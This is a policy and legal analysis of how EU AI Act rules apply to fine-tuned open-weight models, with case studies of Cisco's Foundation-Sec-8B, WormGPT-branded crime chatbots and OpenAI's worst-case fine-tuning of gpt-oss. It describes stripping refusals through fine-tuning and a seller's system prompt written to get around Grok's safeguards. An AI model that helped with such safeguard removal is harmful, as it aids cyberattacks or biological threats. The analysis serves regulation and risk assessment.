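A signatory may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The Code does not forbid open weights, but it requires safeguards robust enough for the way the provider plans to distribute the model.

This condition is hard to meet for an open-weight model because users can bypass filters and fine-tune away its refusals. Two of the Code's example measures could still help: filtering the training data, and withholding the weights while the provider monitors use through a controlled service. If neither is enough, the provider would have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without its refusals.

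The provider gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time it places the model on the market. In the report, the provider must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable. For an open-weight model, one such condition might be the release of a public dataset that makes hazardous fine-tuning much easier.

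A provider that publishes a model's weights no longer has to secure them, but it must still monitor the model. Samwald and colleagues' examples of monitoring suited to open weights include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. The provider must also tell downstream modifiers and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

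The provider must report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The Code does not specify whether an attack using someone else's fine-tuned version counts as involvement of the original model. The words "directly or indirectly" suggest that it could, and a cautious provider would report such an attack.

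A dangerous derivative might also show that the original assessment was wrong. The provider would then have to update its report and reassess the risks, and might have to withdraw the model. But withdrawal does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, these duties can therefore prevent harm mainly before release.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code has a lighter procedure for a model that closely resembles one already judged safe. The provider begins by choosing a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

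- The reference model has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its report. A model already on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can skip this condition.
- The provider has sufficient visibility into the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

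The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions. Its provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also have no known differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

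A model with this status doesn't need evaluation by independent experts. Its provider can also skip the six-monthly Model Report update that the Code otherwise requires for a provider's most capable models, and need not publish a summary of the report. The provider must still identify the risks and run the benchmarks, because otherwise it could not show that the model qualifies.

Original developers can use this procedure for their own specialized editions, and so can a modifier that has passed the one-third threshold. The modifier may find it harder to show that it knows the reference model well enough. The Code presumes that a company has sufficient visibility into the reference model if it has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but may know little about the training data or the developer's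 own tests.

Signatories make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model specialized for cybersecurity that scores better than the original on hacking tasks would fail for cyberattacks, though it might pass for biological weapons. A version that no longer refuses harmful requests might score no higher than the original on any benchmark but would still fail if the missing safeguards materially increased the risk. A version specialized for translation would probably pass for every risk.

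This compares what the two models can do, so it tracks hazard much more closely than the one-third test. Under it, a specialized cybersecurity model made with 0.1% of the original compute would need full scrutiny. But the comparison applies only to companies that are already providers, and the outside maker of such a model normally isn't one.

The exception for older models is a weakness. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even though nobody assessed it under the Code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment they skipped.

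### Base models below 10^25 FLOP

None of this applies to the many general-purpose models without systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and incident reporting only among the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

A model below the threshold can still be quite capable. Training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a firm fine-tunes this model for virology with 1% of the original compute, it uses 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the 2.1 × 10^24 at which it would become a provider. Neither the original developer nor the firm has to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

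The Commission can close this gap for a particular model by designating it as a model with systemic risk. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which reproduces the Act's text, the Commission may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

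SpringLex's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the Annex XIII criteria for this decision, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute. The European Commission has also pointed to the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Most of these criteria describe a model's size or reach, so a small specialized model used by a few dozen people would score low on them.

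The wording on designation is not limited to models trained from scratch, so the Commission could in principle designate a derivative. The derivative would have to be general-purpose, which most fine-tuned language models probably are. Equivalence with the most advanced models would be harder to show if the derivative matched them in virology but lagged well behind in everything else. The Commission could rely on the word "impact", since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects on public health and public security.

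It is also unclear who would have to comply if the Commission designated a derivative as a model with systemic risk. Article 55 binds providers, and a developer who modifies a model using less than a third of the original training compute is not normally the provider of the modified model. To apply Article 55 to that developer, the Commission would have to establish that the modification was significant despite the small amount of compute, and that the modified model posed systemic risk. Evidence of a large increase in dangerous capability might support both findings, but the Commission would be departing from its own one-third rule of thumb.

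Designating the base model would be simpler. Its provider would then have to assess foreseeable modifications, like any other provider subject to Article 55. However, the Commission would probably act only after someone had shown that the model could be made hazardous, when the weights were already public. According to the text published by Hannes Snellman, the provider could also ask the Commission to reconsider by giving objective, detailed and new reasons.

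### Rules for AI systems

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, and these rules do not depend on training compute. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside safety checks under other EU laws.

Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It has no heading for biological research or finding software vulnerabilities. A tool is therefore not high-risk merely because it designs proteins, even if some could be toxic. The same model could be part of a high-risk system if a company sold it for diagnosing disease, because many medical devices need third-party assessment, which can make the AI in them high-risk.

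Cybersecurity tools come closer to qualifying as high-risk, since Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. But one of the Act's recitals excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that looks for weaknesses in a power company's network would usually fall outside the high-risk rules, even if someone used it to attack the network.

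These categories are meant to protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions by AI systems in ordinary use, such as wrongly rejecting a job application. They depend on the purpose that the provider intends, and a provider would not list weapons development or computer crime in its instructions. The Act's list of prohibited practices does not cover these uses either.

### Private and criminal use

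A person becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the EU market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a provider in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* includes free supply, so a company that gives a model away to attract customers can still be a provider.

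The rules are less clear for a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model to a public repository and gains nothing from it. Publishing weights for download can count as placing a model on the market, but only if the upload is part of a commercial activity. Under the model rules, this question seldom matters when the modification used less than one third of the original model's training compute. It would matter more if regulators lowered that threshold, because many uploaders could then argue that they were not acting commercially.

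The Act's rules on general-purpose models don't apply to someone who makes a specialized model and keeps it, because they haven't supplied it to anyone. A terrorist group that fine-tuned a model in secret would therefore break none of these rules. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Individuals who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users, and the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

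Criminal law would cover much of this conduct. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who intentionally produce, sell or distribute programs designed or adapted primarily for such attacks, if they intend the programs to be used that way. A prosecutor could try to apply those offences to a specialized model, but would find it hard to prove intent against someone who had published a general security tool. The offences do not require anyone to test a model in advance, and they apply only to people the police can identify, usually after the model is in circulation.

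### The first information requests

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. On that date, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it gained powers to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Within weeks, it had used its power to request information.

Sources give different dates for when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August, while a legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is much more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers before the AI Office and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already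 received requests.

The Mondaq commentary describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Borak gives the same number for both groups combined, so the size of the safety group is uncertain.

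The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission did not send the requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

Mondaq's description of the requests does not mention a modified model. The recipients and questions remain confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out that one of the requests concerned such a model. That seems unlikely, however, because the power to demand information about general-purpose models applies to providers, and most modifiers are not providers.

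The AI Office could still use the questions about monitoring to find out whether developers of open-weight models keep track of what others make from them. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

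The AI Office may also learn about derivatives from other companies. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. A business that builds on an open-weight model could complain that the original developer failed to address a systemic risk, but it would have to know about the failure and have a reason to report it.

### Who should be responsible for modifications?

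Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risky modifications: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to guard against modifications, or relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. The EU mainly takes the second approach, but to a small extent it also directly regulates modifiers above the one-third compute threshold.

Regulating modifiers directly lets an authority act against the person who created the danger. It would also clarify the legal duties of well-meaning modifiers, and even a simple registration duty would show regulators who is making which models. The number of modifiers makes this difficult. The Hugging Face repository reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many apparently modified versions of others. Most modifiers are small, and compliance costs could drive some out of the market. A modifier may also know too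 little about the base model to judge the risk.

Requiring original developers to guard against modifications keeps the number of regulated companies small and places the duty on those with the most money and expertise. A developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can vet customers, inspect their data and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It might also be overly cautious and ban useful modifications, or monitor customers constantly. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models.

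They also warn that a company might escape restrictions on its own training by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. The EU's guidelines partly address this by treating a modification made on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own work.

Voluntary guidance needs no new legislation and lets governments try out requirements before making them binding. It might also influence what courts consider reasonable care. Negligence law can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, and it burdens only those who cause harm. But a victim would have to prove what the modifier did and that it caused the harm, which is difficult without access to the model. Neither approach would do much to deter someone who wants a weapon.

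Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring original developers to consider modifications. They would add targeted duties on modifiers later if the evidence supports them. In their sketch of these duties, a modifier would be covered only if the base model was regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the risk might now be unacceptable. A covered modifier would have to register and show either that the modification had not increased the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had adequate safeguards.

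Unlike the one-third test, this proposal would cover a group that used 0.1% of the original compute to remove the refusals from a model with systemic risk, because heavy use of compute would be only one of several warning signs. The proposal's example of a high initial compute level is 10% of the threshold at which the original model becomes regulated. If the EU applied that to its systemic-risk threshold, the level would be 10^24 FLOP. A modification of the base model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would reach that level at 0.2% of the original compute, instead of at one third.

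The proposal would not help with base models below the systemic-risk threshold. Williams and colleagues exclude modifications of unregulated models because they want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to more models. They accept that a less advanced model could in theory become unacceptably dangerous after significant enhancement. If the EU limited the new duties to models with systemic risk, they would not cover the specialized virology model in the earlier example.

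Their case for waiting is also weaker for catastrophic risks than for common ones. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modified models causing harm, possibly because harm is hard to trace to a modification, and they would treat further cases as a reason to regulate. That approach is sensible for fraud or fake images, where regulators can learn from many small incidents. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, the first clear case might come too late, so regulators would have to rely on tests of what such models can do.

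## Cybersecurity specialists: Foundation-Sec-8B and tools sold as WormGPT

Cisco, the network equipment company, made Foundation-Sec-8B by giving extra cybersecurity training to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Anyone can download Foundation-Sec-8B. Based on details Cisco has published, the extra training used an estimated 0.03% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 8B, roughly a thousandth of the amount that would make Cisco a provider under the one-third test.

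Since 2023, several sellers have used the name WormGPT for chatbots that help with crime. Some of these may be fine-tuned models, but at least one is apparently an ordinary commercial model with altered instructions, so a law about modified models would not cover it.

### How Cisco made its model

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to give a general model broad security knowledge that others could build on. Cisco's crawlers gathered over 4 TiB of raw web data. The team removed irrelevant, low-quality and duplicate material, leaving about 25 GiB of text (5.1 billion tokens), and then continued Llama's pre-training on it.

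Foundation-Sec-8B's developers compared it with the original Llama, a Llama model almost nine times as large, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, root-cause mapping | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
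| CyberMetric-500 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| SecBench | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 61.7 | 59.3 | not reported | not reported |

Foundation-Sec-8B improves most at root-cause mapping, which means matching a published software vulnerability to the type of weakness that caused it. On this task it roughly equals the much larger Llama. On the two broader security tests it does no better than the model it was made from, and its general knowledge is slightly worse.

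Cisco has since released two chat versions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares the first with Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Cisco's model scored 69.2% on root-cause mapping, against 55.8% for Meta's, and also beat Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. But it scored lower than Meta's 8B model on four of the six security benchmarks. It also scored 60.2% on MMLU, against 67.9% for Meta's, the clearest loss of general ability in the series.

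The second version writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 75.3% on root-cause mapping, the highest score in the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, scored 72.8% on that test but beat it on eight of the ten security benchmarks. The second version also regained most of the lost general knowledge, scoring 68.3% on MMLU against 69.8% for Meta's chat model.

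Cisco ran all these tests itself. The root-cause scores may also partly reflect memorization, since the test uses public vulnerability records and Cisco deliberately avoided filters that would have removed such records from its training data. Yang and colleagues built a similar test to check for this, using recent records that they describe as previously unseen. Cisco's first chat version scored 61.6% on it and Meta's scored 47.3%, so the improvement is probably real, though narrow in scope.

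### The compute fraction

Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That figure covers the family as a whole, but *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses the same number for the 8-billion-parameter model, which its table apparently mislabels as Llama 3.2. The usual approximation then gives:

Base model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

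Modification: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5.1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

Cisco's extra training used 0.034% as much compute as the original model's training. To become a provider, Cisco would have had to use more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 980 times what it used. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the training Cisco did would have cost around $170, far less than collecting and cleaning the data.

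This calculation assumes that Cisco trained on the corpus once. Ten passes would raise the fraction to 0.34%, still about a hundredth of the threshold. Yang and colleagues put the added corpus at 8 billion tokens instead of 5.1 billion, without explaining the difference. With their figure, the fraction for one pass is 0.053%.

The result would be the same even if the base model's compute were not easy to estimate. The Commission's fallback threshold for a model of this class is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a hundred times what Cisco used. Foundation-Sec-8B would also have fallen below the threshold in the much stricter April 2025 draft, 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is about 14 times what Cisco used.

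The reasoning version took more training, though Yang and colleagues do not give the total. They first fine-tuned the model on about two million worked examples, going through the set three times. The examples would have to average over 800,000 tokens each, longer than most books, for this stage to reach a third of Llama's 15 trillion training tokens. They then used reinforcement learning on what they call a relatively small amount of data.

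A Cisco software agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the worked examples. The reasoning model is therefore partly distilled, since its weights started from a Meta model and it learned some of its behaviour from a Google model. The compute Gemini used to write the examples probably doesn't count towards the one-third test, because the Commission defines compute more narrowly for base models without systemic risk.

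### The same knowledge for attack and defence

Security knowledge is "dual-use", meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. An engineer who knows which weakness caused a vulnerability can fix it and look for the same mistake elsewhere, while an intruder can use the same information to choose a target.

Cisco's list of uses shows how close defensive and offensive uses are. Kassianik and colleagues report pilots and deployments in which the model summarises security alerts and checks configurations, but also simulates attackers' behaviour, ranks vulnerabilities by how exploitable they are and suggests routes an attacker might take through a network. Defenders routinely do all of this. In training, the team also gave extra weight to good material on attackers' tactics and techniques, since a model that knew nothing about attacks would be little help in stopping them.

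Compute can't be used to tell the two purposes apart, because D in the formula 6 × P × D is the number of tokens, whatever they contain. Training a model on 5.1 billion tokens of security advisories takes the same compute as training it on 5.1 billion tokens of stolen malware code.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that a benign research tool and a tool for creating threats are often "separated only by the developer's intent and the absence of ethical guardrails". For example, Kassianik and colleagues describe WhiteRabbitNeo, another security model built on Llama 3.1, as uncensored and tuned for offensive work. Weerawardhena and colleagues describe its successor, DeepHat, in the same way and also mention red teaming, in which professionals attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences.

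On the four security benchmarks in the table, the 8-billion-parameter WhiteRabbitNeo scored within one percentage point of the Llama model it came from. A regulator who compared only the two models' knowledge would conclude that almost nothing had changed, although the developer had aimed to remove the refusals. WhiteRabbitNeo may have needed less compute than Foundation-Sec-8B. Kassianik and colleagues say existing security models were typically trained on under 2 billion tokens. Training this base model on that much data would take at most 0.013% of the compute originally used to train it.

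None of this shows that WhiteRabbitNeo is more dangerous in practice. The benchmarks mostly test what a model knows about security, and Cisco did not measure whether any of the models could break into a computer. OpenAI examined that more directly when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for cyber operations. Kassianik and colleagues say they did not design Foundation-Sec-8B for coding, which much offensive work requires.

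Foundation-Sec-8B's developers argue that releasing the model helps defenders catch up, because restrictions on commercial models hinder legitimate security work while serious attackers can afford to train their own. This is plausible for well-funded groups, but less convincing for attackers who can download a model and could not train one. Judging by the modest gains in the table, however, this particular model would probably give those attackers little they could not get from Llama.

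### What is behind the WormGPT name

The first WormGPT appeared on an underground forum in mid-2023. According to Unit 42, WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on data about malware. The original seller closed the service that August after press coverage, and others then used the name. CyberScoop reports that such tools are usually "cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets".

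Two sellers advertised later versions of WormGPT, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Cato Networks, a security company, investigated both versions in 2025 to find out whether criminals had begun to train their own models. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) concludes that the criminals had adapted existing models.

The February version ran on Grok, xAI's commercial model. Simonovich found that the seller passed customers' requests to Grok through xAI's paid interface, along with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation). The seller had written this prompt to get around Grok's safeguards. There is no sign that anyone changed the model's weights.

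Simonovich has high confidence that the October version ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI. He thinks the seller probably also fine-tuned it on illicit data, but he presents no direct evidence of this. His findings about both tools rest largely on the chatbots' output about themselves, including their instructions. Such output can be wrong about a model's origins, so it is weaker evidence than inspecting the weights would be.

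WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025 for $50 a month, is harder to classify. Unit 42 calls it a purpose-built malicious model, but also reports that the sellers neither confirm nor deny that they fine-tuned anything. The "purpose-built" label therefore describes the tool's purpose and doesn't establish how it was made. KawaiiGPT, a free rival, is presented as a custom model, but Unit 42 leaves open whether it is one.

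Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, because customers may pay more for a specialized model than for access to one they could use themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an example, a criminal service called Xanthorox. Its sellers presented it as an independent model, but it relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. Xanthorox does not use the WormGPT name, so this example proves nothing about WormGPT 4, but it is a good reason to doubt such advertising.

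### Why altered instructions matter in law

Laws about modified models don't cover the Grok version, because its seller changed the instructions and left the weights alone. The compute fraction is therefore zero, and lowering the threshold from one third to even 0.001% would make no difference. Hacker and Holweg's broader test would probably miss this tool too, since it treats a jailbreak as a substantial modification when someone manipulates the model's parameters.

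Instructions can nevertheless change a model's behaviour a great deal. Yang and colleagues gave Cisco's reasoning model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. With the same weights, the model refused or safely handled 93% of them when given a suitable system prompt and 54% without one. Anyone who downloads the model can remove the prompt, and Cisco recommends adding separate filters.

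For the Grok version, the EU's distinction between a model and a system is more useful. The seller built a system around someone else's model, as the developers of AlienChat did in the Chinese case. The weights remained on xAI's servers, so xAI could have detected the misuse and closed the seller's account. If that Grok model has systemic risk, the AI Act requires xAI to assess and reduce risks of this kind.

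Mistral would have no such control over a downloaded copy of Mixtral, and fine-tuned weights could circulate long after the service that first sold them shut down. A rule about modified models could at least apply to those weights.

The criminal offences in the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems do not depend on whether anyone trained a model. Intent should be easier to prove for tools sold as WormGPT than for a general security tool, because their sellers advertise to criminals. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a general chatbot with altered instructions is a program designed or adapted primarily for such attacks.

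### Both under the one-third test

Cisco falls far below the threshold, so it has no duties as a provider of Foundation-Sec-8B under the general-purpose rules. It doesn't need the exception for narrow models and could hardly use it, since the model still answers questions across the 57 subjects in MMLU almost as well as Llama does. Llama 3.1 8B, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, counts as general-purpose but used only about 7% of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, Meta need not assess what others might make from it. Meta released the model in July 2024, so even the ordinary documentation duties do not bind Meta until August 2027.

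The original WormGPT may have fallen outside these rules because the one-third test applies only to changes to general-purpose models, and its base model, GPT-J, was probably not one. A model with GPT-J's 6 billion parameters reaches the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP only after about 2.8 trillion training tokens. Llama 2, which came out two years after GPT-J, was trained on fewer tokens than that, so GPT-J was very probably below the threshold.

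The Mixtral version would count as a modification if the seller did fine-tune it, but nothing suggests that the seller used anything close to a third of Mixtral's training compute. The Grok version involves no modification. WormGPT 4 may or may not involve one, and the Commission would struggle to find out, because it could not demand information from an anonymous seller without first having grounds to treat that seller as a provider.

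## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned one version for biology and another for cybersecurity to see how dangerous an outsider could make the model. It concluded that neither version reached the "High" capability level in its safety policy, then released only the original weights. Training gpt-oss-120b probably took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP or less. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and far below the thresholds in American state laws, so those laws did not require the test.

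### What OpenAI wanted to know

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a determined attacker can fine-tune the model first, which those refusal rates don't account for. The OpenAI team asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with models people could already use, and how much more capable hostile fine-tuning could make it.

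OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for chips. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. It then trained separate versions for the two fields.

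"High" comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had judged o3, its own closed model, to be below High in both fields, so the team used it as the main comparison. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

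### Biology results

The biology version did well on written questions but badly at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with human scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Most of its results are in words because OpenAI published the models' scores mainly as charts.

| Test | What it measures | Human score, and how the biology version did | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
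|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% for experts; above | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Facts known mainly to people in the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers; below | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% for experts; below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
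| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert; below | Lower | Clearly higher |

The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so much of the improvement on that test came from removing the refusals rather than teaching the model more biology.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided four further tests. The fine-tuned versions averaged about the same as o3 on these, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model by hand and, OpenAI reports, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

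OpenAI's two documents report different rankings on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the biology version one point ahead of o3, while the model card ranks o3 first. The likely reason is that OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss for the study and the released version for the card. A one-point difference is too small to matter much.

### Cybersecurity results

Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved much less. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the cybersecurity version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but by less than the margin of error. OpenAI puts it three percentage points below o3. None of the other methods OpenAI tried for drawing out more ability added more than four points.

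The harder test was a set of five simulated networks, where the model had to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five.

OpenAI attributes the small gains partly to the original model never having refused these tasks, which left no refusals to remove. Most of the failures had little to do with security and came instead from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in working independently, and a little more training on security did not fix these problems. This fits the earlier evidence that the base model's abilities roughly limit those of a specialized model made from it.

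OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The team also concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them.

### How far the results can be trusted

The conclusion about existing open models is probably cautious. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not its rivals, and most of the rivals had no web access in the tests. An attacker could have got better results from them than OpenAI did, so the comparison tends to overstate what gpt-oss added.

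A developer that relies only on such comparisons could release any model that is about as dangerous as the last one released. A series of small steps could then take open models to High without any single release looking like a large change. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers must also consider absolute risk.

The claim about absolute risk is harder to support. The study's "worst case" is only how far one company got with the data and methods it had in 2025. The team lists several reasons why it may have fallen short of the upper limit, including small training sets, simple tools and the lack of any further pre-training. The tests are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They measure whether a model can spot a mistake in a written procedure, but not whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory. Poor scores therefore give some reassurance,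 but less than a trial with real novices would.

The comparison models are also badly out of date. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, OpenAI reported 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b without tools. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives 91.1% for Kimi K2.6, a successor to one of the 2025 comparison models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9%, compared with 40.1% for the open-weight GLM 5.2. The gaps are large, though the figures are only roughly comparable because different companies ran the tests.

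An attacker now has better open models to start from, so gpt-oss adds even less to the danger than it did in 2025. But an attacker may also be able to make gpt-oss itself more capable than was possible then, because training methods have improved and newer models can supply better training material. OpenAI's 2025 result is also weak evidence of what hostile fine-tuning could do to a stronger base model, especially in cybersecurity, where the team wrote that the best models were still well below expert attackers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts that by April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance.

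### The outside reviewers

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was one of three outside reviewers, along with SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI says it asked them to review its methods, not repeat the experiments, because the fine-tuning took so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent.

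METR's review was limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The draft results and transcripts METR first saw came from fine-tuning o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

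METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of them as adopted, and METR counts eight. Several led to improvements, including a corrected version of ProtocolQA, better reporting of refusals and a clearer description of the imagined attacker.

The main disagreement was over what "High" means in practice. METR asked which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High, and why. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose or explain them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss scored, but not whether those scores justify OpenAI's conclusion.

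The decision was close. METR notes that o3 was already near the threshold and had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI refused, saying that this would leave a major gap. OpenAI has since added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also falls short of the experts, so the conclusion depends less on a single test.

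OpenAI turned down two other urgent recommendations. The first was to run all the tests with a more elaborate set-up, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one counts. OpenAI expected little gain from this. The second was to measure how far an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in questions, so measuring this would reveal little about malicious tasks. This objection to the tests is fair, but it does not answer the reviewers' question.

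The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was less convinced by the result. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect meet the High threshold for biology at perhaps 25%, and at 35% for o3. If o3 may have been High, scoring below it is weaker evidence of safety. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but thought it would save lives on balance over the longer term. These are one person's rough estimates, which nobody has a good way to check.

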